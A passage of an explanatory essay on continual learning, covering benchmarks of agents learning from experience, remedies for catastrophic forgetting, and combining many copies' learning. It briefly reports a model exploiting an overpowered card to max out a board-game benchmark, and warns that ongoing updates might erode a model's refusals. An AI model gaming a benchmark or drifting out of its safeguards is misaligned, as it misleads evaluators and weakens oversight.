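The study covers one company and one kind of job, and most of it compares workers who received the assistant at different times, because the company did not assign it at random. The model also only assisted workers, who remained responsible for judging when its advice was wrong. Chat support is close to an ideal case for copying expertise, because almost everything a good worker does for the customer appears in the text, and the company soon learns whether the problem is solved. Such records would include the payroll engineer's explanation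 of "stuck", but not her phone call to the database team or much of the work of a surgeon or a machinist. The study is still a serious counterexample to the fourth position for knowledge that leaves traces in text, since much of that knowledge was tacit in the ordinary sense that nobody had set it out as rules.

The small fall in quality among the best workers may matter more in the long run. The assistant was trained on their conversations, and the company did not pay them for that. If they come to accept suggestions slightly worse than what they would have written, or see no reason to look for better answers, the next model will have less to learn from them. When customers bring problems no one has seen before, somebody still has to work out the first good answer.

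## Tests of whether AI agents improve with experience

If Lambert is right, notes and a long context should make an agent much better at its hundredth task at a firm than at its first, whereas Patel would expect only a slight improvement. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) can't settle this, because researchers clear the model's context after each task. The score shows what the model can do from a fresh start, so a strong model may score 90% without learning anything during the test.

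Keeping the context between tasks isn't enough to test whether a model learns from experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of a series of competition mathematics problems. Solving one need not help with the next, so even an excellent learner would have little to learn. Tests of memory over long conversations measure whether a model remembers facts, which may not improve its work. Asawa wants tasks that share something the model could not have picked up in training, with enough feedback for the model to discover it.

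### Measuring gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning by running each system in two ways on the same tasks. In one case the system keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(fresh start),

where r is the reward, or score. A hard task lowers both terms and a strong model raises both, so what remains is the effect of the experience. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the room that was left for improvement:

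normalized gain = (average reward with experience − average reward from a fresh start) / (maximum reward − average reward from a fresh start).

One task gives an agent up to 15 queries to find the answer to a question in an unfamiliar database. The reward is the share of queries left unused. Suppose an agent needs 12 queries without experience and six with it. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the maximum reward is 1, the largest possible gain was 0.8, so the normalized gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. A stronger agent that needs three queries both times scores 0.8 each time. Its gain is zero because it has learned nothing, but an employer should probably still choose it.

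Normalized gain is less reliable for agents that start out strong. If luck raises the second agent's reward from 0.8 to 0.82, its normalized gain is 10%, while the same 0.02 increase would add only 2.5 percentage points to the first agent's normalized gain.

### Six jobs with something to learn

Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It contains 301 tasks in six sequences. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

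| Job | Tasks | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported problems in one codebase | 19 | How the code is organized |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Estimating patients' survival across medical studies | 20 | How the studies' definitions relate to one another |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
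| Playing poker against one opponent | 120 | The opponent's weaknesses |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

The database holds Amazon product reviews, but its designers disguised the names of tables and columns. They also stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these quirks early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through the test, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

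Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for retaining experience, and planned five runs of each. The simplest method, plain context, gives the model the whole record of earlier tasks. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0, a memory system, automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE, another memory system, updates a playbook after each task. The programming agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long session and compress it as it grows.

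Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context had the best normalized gain, 25.4%. Claude Code reached 23.9% with the same model. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, reached 19.5% with plain context, although the margins of error overlap. Five of the combinations used GPT-5.4, so they provide the fairest comparison between ways of keeping experience. Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, lists somewhat different figures for these five.

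| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Normalized gain, paper | Normalized gain, leaderboard | Cost of one run through all six jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Plain context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE and the notepad with this model, but Mem0 did at least as well as plain context. The notepad's figure is also twice as high in one source as in the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned slightly more with a notepad than without one. A safer conclusion is that no memory system had a dependable advantage over keeping everything in context, and that the expensive ones were not worth their price.

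### What the agents got wrong

The best system clearly learned in the sales and radio jobs. In the database job, much of its gain came from avoiding failures, because the fresh-start version often scored zero. It learned very little about poker, the medical studies or the codebase. The codebase result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to use agents as long-serving staff, since new engineers do get to know their employer's code.

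Asawa's talk describes two failures in detail. In the sales job, an agent took its first score to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered it. It took the next score to mean that the new forecast was too low, but it had lost the earlier lesson and returned to the first forecast instead of trying something in between. In the medical job, an agent with a notepad had useful definitions available but dismissed them as belonging to a different study, although they applied. Some agents in the database job also kept their first wrong beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

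Asawa and colleagues separate these two kinds of failure by looking at when the gain occurs. An agent's gain on the first task after a change in the job measures how much old knowledge it carried over, and its gain on the tasks that follow measures how well it picks up new information. GPT-5.4 with plain context, and ACE with the same model, had almost no gain on the first task after a change. They benefited mainly from repeated tasks of one type and did worse whenever the type changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most knowledge but adapted less well. An experienced employee has to keep old knowledge and also learn new information, because a change such as a database migration makes only some of what she knows obsolete.

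These results come from sequences of at most 120 tasks. Asawa accepts that longer ones might expose the limits of plain context, which works only while the whole record fits. The benchmark's first round also didn't test any method that changes the model's weights, so its results don't show how well retraining works. There is no human score yet to compare with 25.4%. People may not be able to earn the maximum reward either, and Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of the jobs.

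In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve combinations. None included a model newer than Opus 4.7, from April, so evidence about later models has to come from other tests.

### Experience that gets in the way

How much an agent appears to learn depends heavily on what its tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of sequences of coding, research and language tasks. The first kind was designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful again later, while the second kind was not designed to ensure this. The first kind showed clear differences between memory designs. On the second kind, and on separate tasks held back for testing, the gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse.

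*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a lesson from one family of tasks could do harm in another. An agent repaired code over 12 rounds that included several families. When it retrieved only the lessons from the family it was working on, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, memory sorted by family scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory scored 0.008 lower than no updates at all. At the payroll firm, a note that "stuck" means waiting for approval may be wrong for every hospital except the one that prompted it.

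Other tests are more favorable to memory. *SCLATE* (2026) covers ten models over 346 rounds, and every arrangement with memory beat the same agent without it. An additional memory system did at least as well as the agent's built-in memory in 39 of 50 comparisons. These results contradict Continual Learning Bench less than they seem to, because *SCLATE* tests whether some memory is better than none, while Continual Learning Bench tests whether selected memories are better than the full record.

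*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found some of the largest improvements. Agents did chores in a simulated home, such as tidying a room, by choosing from lists of possible actions. Without practice, they completed between 3% and 12% of the harder chores, with an average of about 8% across eight combinations of model and software. They then practiced on two simpler chores with related steps. The average rose to 35% when agents had the full record of this practice in context, and to 30% when they had a short written summary. The normalized gain with the full record was about 29%, close to the best result on Continual Learning Bench.

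Some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the test. An agent could take only three steps more than the shortest solution, and with practice it chose fewer impossible actions. This is still learning, since workers learn similar things in their first week, but agents seem to learn most of it quickly. One practice chore gave most of the benefit, and more chores brought no consistent improvement.

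### Finding the same answer sooner

Experience might also make an agent faster without improving its final work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and the other started each problem with an empty workspace. The study appeared in November and included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so it covers newer models than Continual Learning Bench.

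Experience gave all five agents an early lead over the same agents without it. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the lead averaged 24 points out of 100. By the deadline it had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two agents still scored higher with experience. Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with experience than without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.8 points lower.

Qin and colleagues also averaged the agent's best score so far over the whole session, counting it as zero until the agent submitted a working solution. Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points on this measure and submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. If that solution scored 70 points, submitting it 9.2 minutes earlier in a 30-minute session would by itself add about 21.5 points (70 × 9.2/30). Much of what the agent kept may therefore have been working code and familiarity with the procedure, rather than a better understanding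 of forecasting.

To separate these, Qin and colleagues gave agents relevant insights that an agent had written earlier, insights shuffled between tasks, or no memory. Relevant insights changed where the agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. They conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. Most of their comparisons use a single pair of runs, so small differences between agents mean little. The shrinking lead, however, appears in the average of all five.

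The head start could be worth a lot to an employer who pays by the hour, but it matters less for a research problem where someone will wait for the best answer. Learning may look more helpful in the chore and database tests than in machine-learning research because the first two penalize wasted steps.

The returns to more time on a single problem also diminish. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, let models work for up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Average performance closely followed the curve

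S(t) = M / (1 + (h/t)ᵝ),

where t is the time in hours, M is the level the curve approaches, h is the time it takes to reach half of M, and β sets how gradual the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, M was 0.55, h was 0.8 and β was 0.93. The formula gives about 30% after one hour, 48% after six and 51% after twelve. The curve doesn't isolate learning, however, because a model with more time can also just do more work.

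*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a similar problem. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each has five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one setting, the agent gets one attempt at each level. In the other, it gets feedback after a failure and may try once more. Allowing the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. But this comparison measures whether agents can correct a piece of work after a reviewer points out its faults, not whether they do the next piece better. It also includes no version of the agent that forgets the earlier levels, so it can't show whether remembering them helps.

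The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would score almost the same, passing about 46% of levels and completing about 24% of tasks. The headline scores are therefore not evidence of learning, but they don't rule it out, since later levels may be harder and the agent may have improved just enough to offset the added difficulty.

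### A board game that newer models began to learn

The clearest change over time is on a test where models at first showed almost no learning. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The game is a fairly obscure card-based one about exploring a wilderness. The models could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement, and all stayed far below an expert who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

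The models kept making the same tactical mistake of losing too many cards to "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and a random player 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Each model also used a single one of the 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice games. Even a strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives at first, though a more specific guide later helped more. The models' poor results therefore came partly from bad notes and partly from making poor use of good ones.

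Epoch AI later introduced its own measure of gain, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model plays eight practice games and two that count, and Epoch takes the better score of the two. It then subtracts the same model's score when it plays only the two games that count. In July 2026 the differences were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

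Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes. In July, Generality Labs, an outside auditor, had found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes a similar change in another set of unfamiliar games. Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented, and its notes were more precise than other models'.

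A high score on the board game is not enough to show learning either. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had also used the card. Epoch banned it because it let players avoid most of the game's difficulties. A perfect score doesn't show whether the model learned the card's power over several games or was clever enough to recognize it on first reading the card list.

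After the ban, Astra's average score was above the median human's, and it occasionally matched the best human score. Thirteen people completed Epoch's comparison. Epoch had to measure their learning as the difference between their first and last games, because a person who has played can't become a beginner again. The amounts that Astra and the people learned therefore can't be compared directly, although their scores can.

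These results conflict with those of Continual Learning Bench on how much of the record a model should keep. Epoch had models summarize their context when it reached either 250,000 tokens or around 90% of its limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower threshold, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Keeping everything may be best for some models over a few dozen short tasks but hurt others in a game that takes people hours.

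### Developers who already knew their code

None of these benchmarks includes anyone who has done the job for years. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, came closer to this in a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The 16 participants maintained large open-source programs that they had worked on for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

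Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a margin of error from about 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

METR found evidence for several causes of the slowdown, including unwritten knowledge of the code. A developer explained that his team knew what data would pass through a program and which odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions. It was very hard to give a model this kind of background. AI also slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Both findings fit the comparison between the payroll engineer and the new copy. But developers also spent time checking and cleaning up the models' often unreliable output, so the 19% slowdown doesn't measure the value of unwritten knowledge alone.

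In August 2025 METR published a smaller study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real open-source tasks without a developer. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. They lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's code standards. Some of those standards are specific to the project, but many apply to all good software, and a better model could meet them without learning anything about the project.

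METR's next trial began that month with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026 METR estimated that AI reduced the time for a task by 18% among developers from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, though a small slowdown was still possible in both groups. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so METR thinks the real saving was larger. It decided to change the experiment's design as a result.

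Unwritten knowledge evidently did not stop the tools from becoming more useful. The newer tools may have been better at programming, or at finding what they needed in the written code. METR did not compare a tool that kept its experience of a codebase with the same tool without that experience, so we can't tell from its trials how much of the improvement, if any, came from learning on the job.

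## How a model takes in new knowledge without losing the old

The agents in these tests kept their experience as text or files, and their weights did not change. A lesson stored in the weights would take up no room in the context and could include skills that nobody has put into words. Adding new material to the weights is easy, because fine-tuning works like the original training with fewer examples, but it is much harder to do this without damaging what the weights already hold.

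### Why new training damages old skills

For each example, a training program changes the weights W by the rule

W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W).

Here ℓ is the model's error on that example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets how far the weights move. The formula contains only the current example, so it does not account for whether a change that helps with a payroll ticket also worsens the model's French. This does little harm in the original training, because the examples arrive in mixed order and another French sentence soon corrects the damage, but a month of one firm's tickets may contain no French to correct it.

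A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it takes two numbers and answers

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and both weights start at 1. It has one old skill, which is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1). The new example is the input (1, 0), for which the right answer is 3, but the model answers 1. Since the second input is zero, training changes only w₁ and keeps raising it until it reaches 3. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has risen from 2 to 4.

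Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this failure, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It can happen even when a model has room for both the old and the new knowledge. With w₁ at 3 and w₂ at −1, the small model would answer both inputs correctly. Training on the new example alone can't reach those values, because the model's answer to that example doesn't depend on w₂.

Researchers call a model's capacity to learn new things its plasticity, and its capacity to keep old ones its stability. Freezing the weights gives perfect stability and no plasticity. Large, frequent changes to the weights make the model more plastic but less stable. Every remedy for forgetting tries to improve one of these capacities while sacrificing less of the other.

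### Replay, penalties and small additions

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. If the two-weight model alternates between both inputs during training, its weights settle on 3 and −1. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to replay keeps growing. A developer who trained on one new batch a week and replayed every earlier batch each time would process 1,275 batches in 50 weeks (50 × 51/2) instead of 50. Developers can replay a sample instead, but they have to choose one that covers everything the model learned in several rounds of training. A firm that downloads an open model usually doesn't have the original training data to sample from.

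Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to an earlier task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old skill, so F is 1 for both. If L_new is half the squared error, training ends at w₁ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ) and leaves w₂ at 1.

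| Penalty λ | Answer to the new input (should be 3) | Answer to the old input (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The model gets worse on the old input by as much as it improves on the new one. The penalty misses the solution that satisfies both because it treats each weight separately, while the old answer depends only on the sum of the two weights. A penalty that included pairs of weights would find it, but a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Even the simpler penalty requires storing two extra numbers for every weight.

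A third approach freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. The most popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B and A together might hold 131,000, less than 1% as many. An operator can remove the addition and get the original model back exactly. But while the addition is in place, it alters every answer, so the model can still lose old knowledge. A small addition also has limited room for new knowledge.

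### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to keep new knowledge out of the weights a model uses for general work. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. The model uses only a few of these slots for each word fragment it reads.

Training on all the slots that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some of them also helped with grammar and other general tasks. The researchers therefore gave each slot i a score:

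score(i) = (share of the current batch's memory use that goes to i) × log[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)].

N is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is how many of them used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores log(1), or zero, so training doesn't change it. A slot that no batch used gets a multiplier of about 6.9. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

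The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, from many paraphrases of each. To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 11% with their method, 71% with LoRA and 89% when they trained all the weights. Their method used a different updating rule from the other two, but it also caused the least forgetting when all three used the same rule.

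The method originally required a model built with such a memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and again found little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. But both studies taught facts, which a model can also look up in a file. Lin and colleagues hope to help agents get better at programming with experience, but had not tested this.

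### Letting a model teach itself

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, did teach skills. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's answers word for word, even where the model would have put the same point differently. Their method uses the model's in-context learning to produce gentler corrections:

1. The model answers a question without help.
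2. A teacher, which is a version of the same model with an expert's answer in its context, works out how likely it would have been to choose each possible next fragment at every point in that answer.
3. The training program shifts the first version's weights toward the teacher's probabilities.

The method reduces the distance between π(y | x), the probability of an answer y to a question x, and π(y | x, c), the probability of y when the model is also given the expert's answer c. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, because training became unstable when both used the same weights.

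On a test of using software tools, the unaided model solved 42% of problems and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's answers also differed from the original model's about half as much as the answers of a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did.

The main experiments used the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an openly available Chinese model. Before further training, it averaged 65.5 on six tests of existing abilities such as programming and general knowledge.

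| New skill | Score before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities after ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Use of software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

In all three cases, the model learned more with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning and lost less of its existing ability. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill soon after moving on to the next. Self-distillation still caused one sizeable loss that the averages don't show. After chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, compared with a fall to 35.3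 under ordinary fine-tuning.

The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needs 2.5 times the computation. It also needs a model that can learn well from its context. On the chemistry questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion.

### Turning documents into practice

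Organizations have far more documents than expert demonstrations, but training a model directly on documents works badly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and it answered 9% of questions about them fully correctly. When the training used questions and answers generated from the articles, ordinary fine-tuning reached 80% and self-distillation 89%. A model without this additional training reached 91% when it had the right article in its context, so the best training method did only about as well as giving the model the article.

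*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) generates the practice material from written instructions and just three sample questions. A language model splits the instructions into separate rules, invents questions that some of the rules apply to, and checks which rules each question needs. The model answers each question with only those rules in its context, then trains to give the same answers without the rules.

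In one test, a model with eight billion weights had to price shopping carts under 30 discount rules. After training on 8,000 generated questions, it got 36% of the prices right without any rules in its context, which was more than the untrained model got right with all the rules in context. Training on the three sample questions alone produced 3%. The model had its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a stronger system would probably do better both after training and with the rules in context. Asawa and colleagues leave interference between successive updates to future work.

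*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model keeps a store of working data about the text in its context, and the researchers train a much smaller substitute that an operator can load whenever someone asks about that text. The model generates the training material as questions and answers about one passage after another. On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the model answered about as well with the trained store as with the full text in context, and the store used 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 384 gigabytes for a month of a person's experience would shrink to about ten, although a month is more than twice as long as the longest document they tested.

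The damage to other abilities was small. As the trained store grew, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slipped from 54.7 to 54.3. When LoRA held the same kind of material, the score fell to 45.3. But preparing one collection of documents for a model with eight billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight high-end Nvidia processors. The payroll firm could reasonably use that much computing time for its manual and old tickets, but not every time an engineer corrects one sentence.

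### Updating weights during use

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) keep training a model while it is in use. The model predicts each token as it reads, and about every thousand tokens it adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each has a second layer beside it that stays fixed and protects what the model learned before.

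Tandon and colleagues look for starting weights that work well after the model has updated them, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that work well as they are. They run the updates on each training text, measure the model's errors along the way, and adjust the starting weights to reduce those errors. Their largest model had three billion weights. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted what came next slightly better than a standard model, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast.

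The researchers' model was poor at exact recall. When they hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, it found the passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. At the payroll firm, such a model might learn how the hospitals tend to write and still forget an account number, so it would need files as well. Training was also 3.4 times slower on shorter texts, which make up most of what a model trains on. The model also starts each text from the same weights, so the experiments don't show lasting improvement from one job to the next.

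The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, from early 2026, describes a related design called Hope, in which some parts of the network change often and others slowly. Hope's developers modified a Llama model with eight billion weights and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost the first language when it learned the second. A version whose parts changed at three different speeds kept almost all of the first language.

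### How far the experiments go

None of these experiments involved a frontier model or months of real work. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Patel estimates that the largest existing models have about five trillion, more than 350 times as many. The longest document contained about as many tokens as a person reads or thinks in 12 days.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains, and they taught only three skills in a row. Small losses can accumulate over more updates. Suppose a firm updated a model every week, and each update erased the same proportion of its older abilities as one round of self-distillation did. After 50 updates, the average of 65.5 would drop to about 61 if every loss were as small as the one for medical questions, and to about 30 if every loss were as large as the one for chemistry. Losses may not compound this way, and a developer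 could stop or repair them.

Retraining services such as Trajectory's show that companies will pay for models that learn from their work. But a list of customers doesn't show how much those models forget or whether they keep improving after a year.

### Changing a model that is already in service

Companies that run models keep costs down by reading the weights from memory once and applying them to a batch of requests from many customers. They can't combine requests this way if every customer has different weights. At one byte per weight, a separate version of a five-trillion-weight model would fill five terabytes, more than a third of the memory in one of Nvidia's 72-processor cabinets. If a firm asked one question an hour, its version would either occupy that memory all day or have to be loaded each time, while the firm waited.

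Small additions make customizing a model much cheaper. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, existing servers can handle a trained store of working data for each user, while LoRA needs special software to serve many users efficiently. Either addition works only with the model it was trained with, so when the developer releases a better model, a firm has to train its additions again, though it can reuse its notes unchanged. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large companies might still find a fully customized model worthwhile, since a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year.

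The cost of safety testing is harder to reduce. A developer that updated the models of 1,000 customers every week would have 52,000 versions a year to check. The essay warns that a model might stop refusing dangerous requests if new learning changed how it classified them. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals, but they found that fine-tuning on harmless chemistry questions halved a model's score for following instructions, which gives some reason to take the warning seriously. Developers could limit which weights may change and monitor the model in use, but neither would give as much assurance as thoroughly testing a model that stays fixed.

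Bad feedback is a problem even when nobody is hostile. If a hospital clerk confidently gives the wrong reason for a stalled file, a model that trains on the conversation may repeat the mistake to other hospitals. If the model stores what it learns in notes, a developer can find the false entry and delete it. Once the error is spread through the weights, the surest remedy is to return to an earlier version and repeat the later training without that conversation. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert answers and left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. Even with expert answers, their method taught some models to begin with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text, a habit copied from the teacher.

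### Whether working methods only await scaling

The overhang essay argues that continual learning may be closer than most people assume, because models lack only a way to move information from their context into their weights, and several methods now do this on a small scale. These methods form an overhang, a supply of workable techniques that developers haven't yet applied to their best models. The essay predicts a sudden jump in what models can do if one of these techniques scales and no other obstacle appears.

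There is some evidence for this. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, as expected of a method that relies on in-context learning, which frontier models do much better than a model with 14 billion weights. The test-time training results also held up fairly well as the models grew. Neither study needed a fundamentally new kind of network, and a large laboratory could repeat both at a scale that universities can't afford.

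The field's history is a reason for caution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* in 2017, and language models still forget nine years later. One reader of the overhang essay thought the main shortage was data. Models train mostly on books and other finished documents, which rarely show someone failing at a task, receiving feedback and doing better the next time. If so, a laboratory would have to collect or create such records before its larger models could learn well from experience.

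Patel's estimate of another five to ten years concerns human-level learning, which requires more than remembering. In all these experiments, researchers chose what the model should learn and supplied the facts, rules, demonstrations or texts, whereas Patel's editors had to notice for themselves what the audience liked. With these methods, a model also needs a lot of practice for each lesson. A person could read 30 discount rules in a few minutes, while the model in *SIEVE* trained on thousands of generated questions and still made mistakes with most carts. Computers can easily generate practice from a written lesson, so this inefficiency matters much less there than when the only evidence is one puzzled reply from a customer.

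The overhang argument is therefore fairly convincing about storing lessons but much weaker about finding them. The payroll firm might not have to wait for a model that can find lessons itself. If its engineer spent an hour a week choosing corrections worth keeping, existing methods could plausibly add them to a mid-sized model with modest losses in its other abilities. She would still have to choose the corrections, which is the part of learning that Patel thinks will take years to automate.

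## How the learning of many copies can be combined

An engineer can improve one firm's model by picking out useful corrections. Patel's automated firm needs much more, because its central model is supposed to absorb everything that millions of copies have learned. Operators have four ways to combine what copies learn.

| Route | What each copy contributes | What the operator does with it |
|---|---|---|
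| Sharing notes | Text about its work | Puts the text into other copies' contexts |
| Pooling experience | Records of its work and how people reacted | Trains one model on all the records |
| Weight merging | Its own changed weights | Combines them by arithmetic |
| Distilling specialists | Its judgment of another model's answers | Trains a central model to agree with it |

Copies can share notes and pool experience even if their weights never change. Weight merging and distillation require copies that have each been trained separately, since averaging identical weights just gives the same weights. Most current products don't have such copies.

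### Sharing written notes

When copies share a memory store, such as Anthropic's, a note written by one can be available to every other copy at the start of that copy's next session, without any training. Notes also make it easy to keep contradictory lessons apart. If "stuck" means a missing approval at one hospital and a server fault at another, the store can keep both notes, each labelled with its hospital's name.

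The volume of notes makes it difficult to combine what many copies learn. If 1,000 copies each write 1,000 tokens of notes a day, together they fill a million-token context in a day. Each copy can therefore read only a selection, and someone or something has to remove duplicates and errors. If each copy had ten sessions a day, Anthropic's "dreaming" process, which reads up to 100 sessions at a time, would have to run 100 times a day, and the operator would then have to reconcile 100 sets of notes. That seems feasible, but every round of summarizing discards some detail.

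### Training one model on everyone's work

To pool the copies' experience, an operator collects records of what they did and how people responded. A training program converts the responses into scores, the developer trains one model on all the records, and the new model replaces all the copies. The company behind the code editor Cursor does this several times a day.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit while she types. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, so the company has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance p that the user will accept it is at least 25%. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and nothing for staying silent. The expected score for making a suggestion is then

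0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. (The real scoring is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.) The training program moves the weights θ in the direction given by the average of

R · ∇ log π(a | s, θ),

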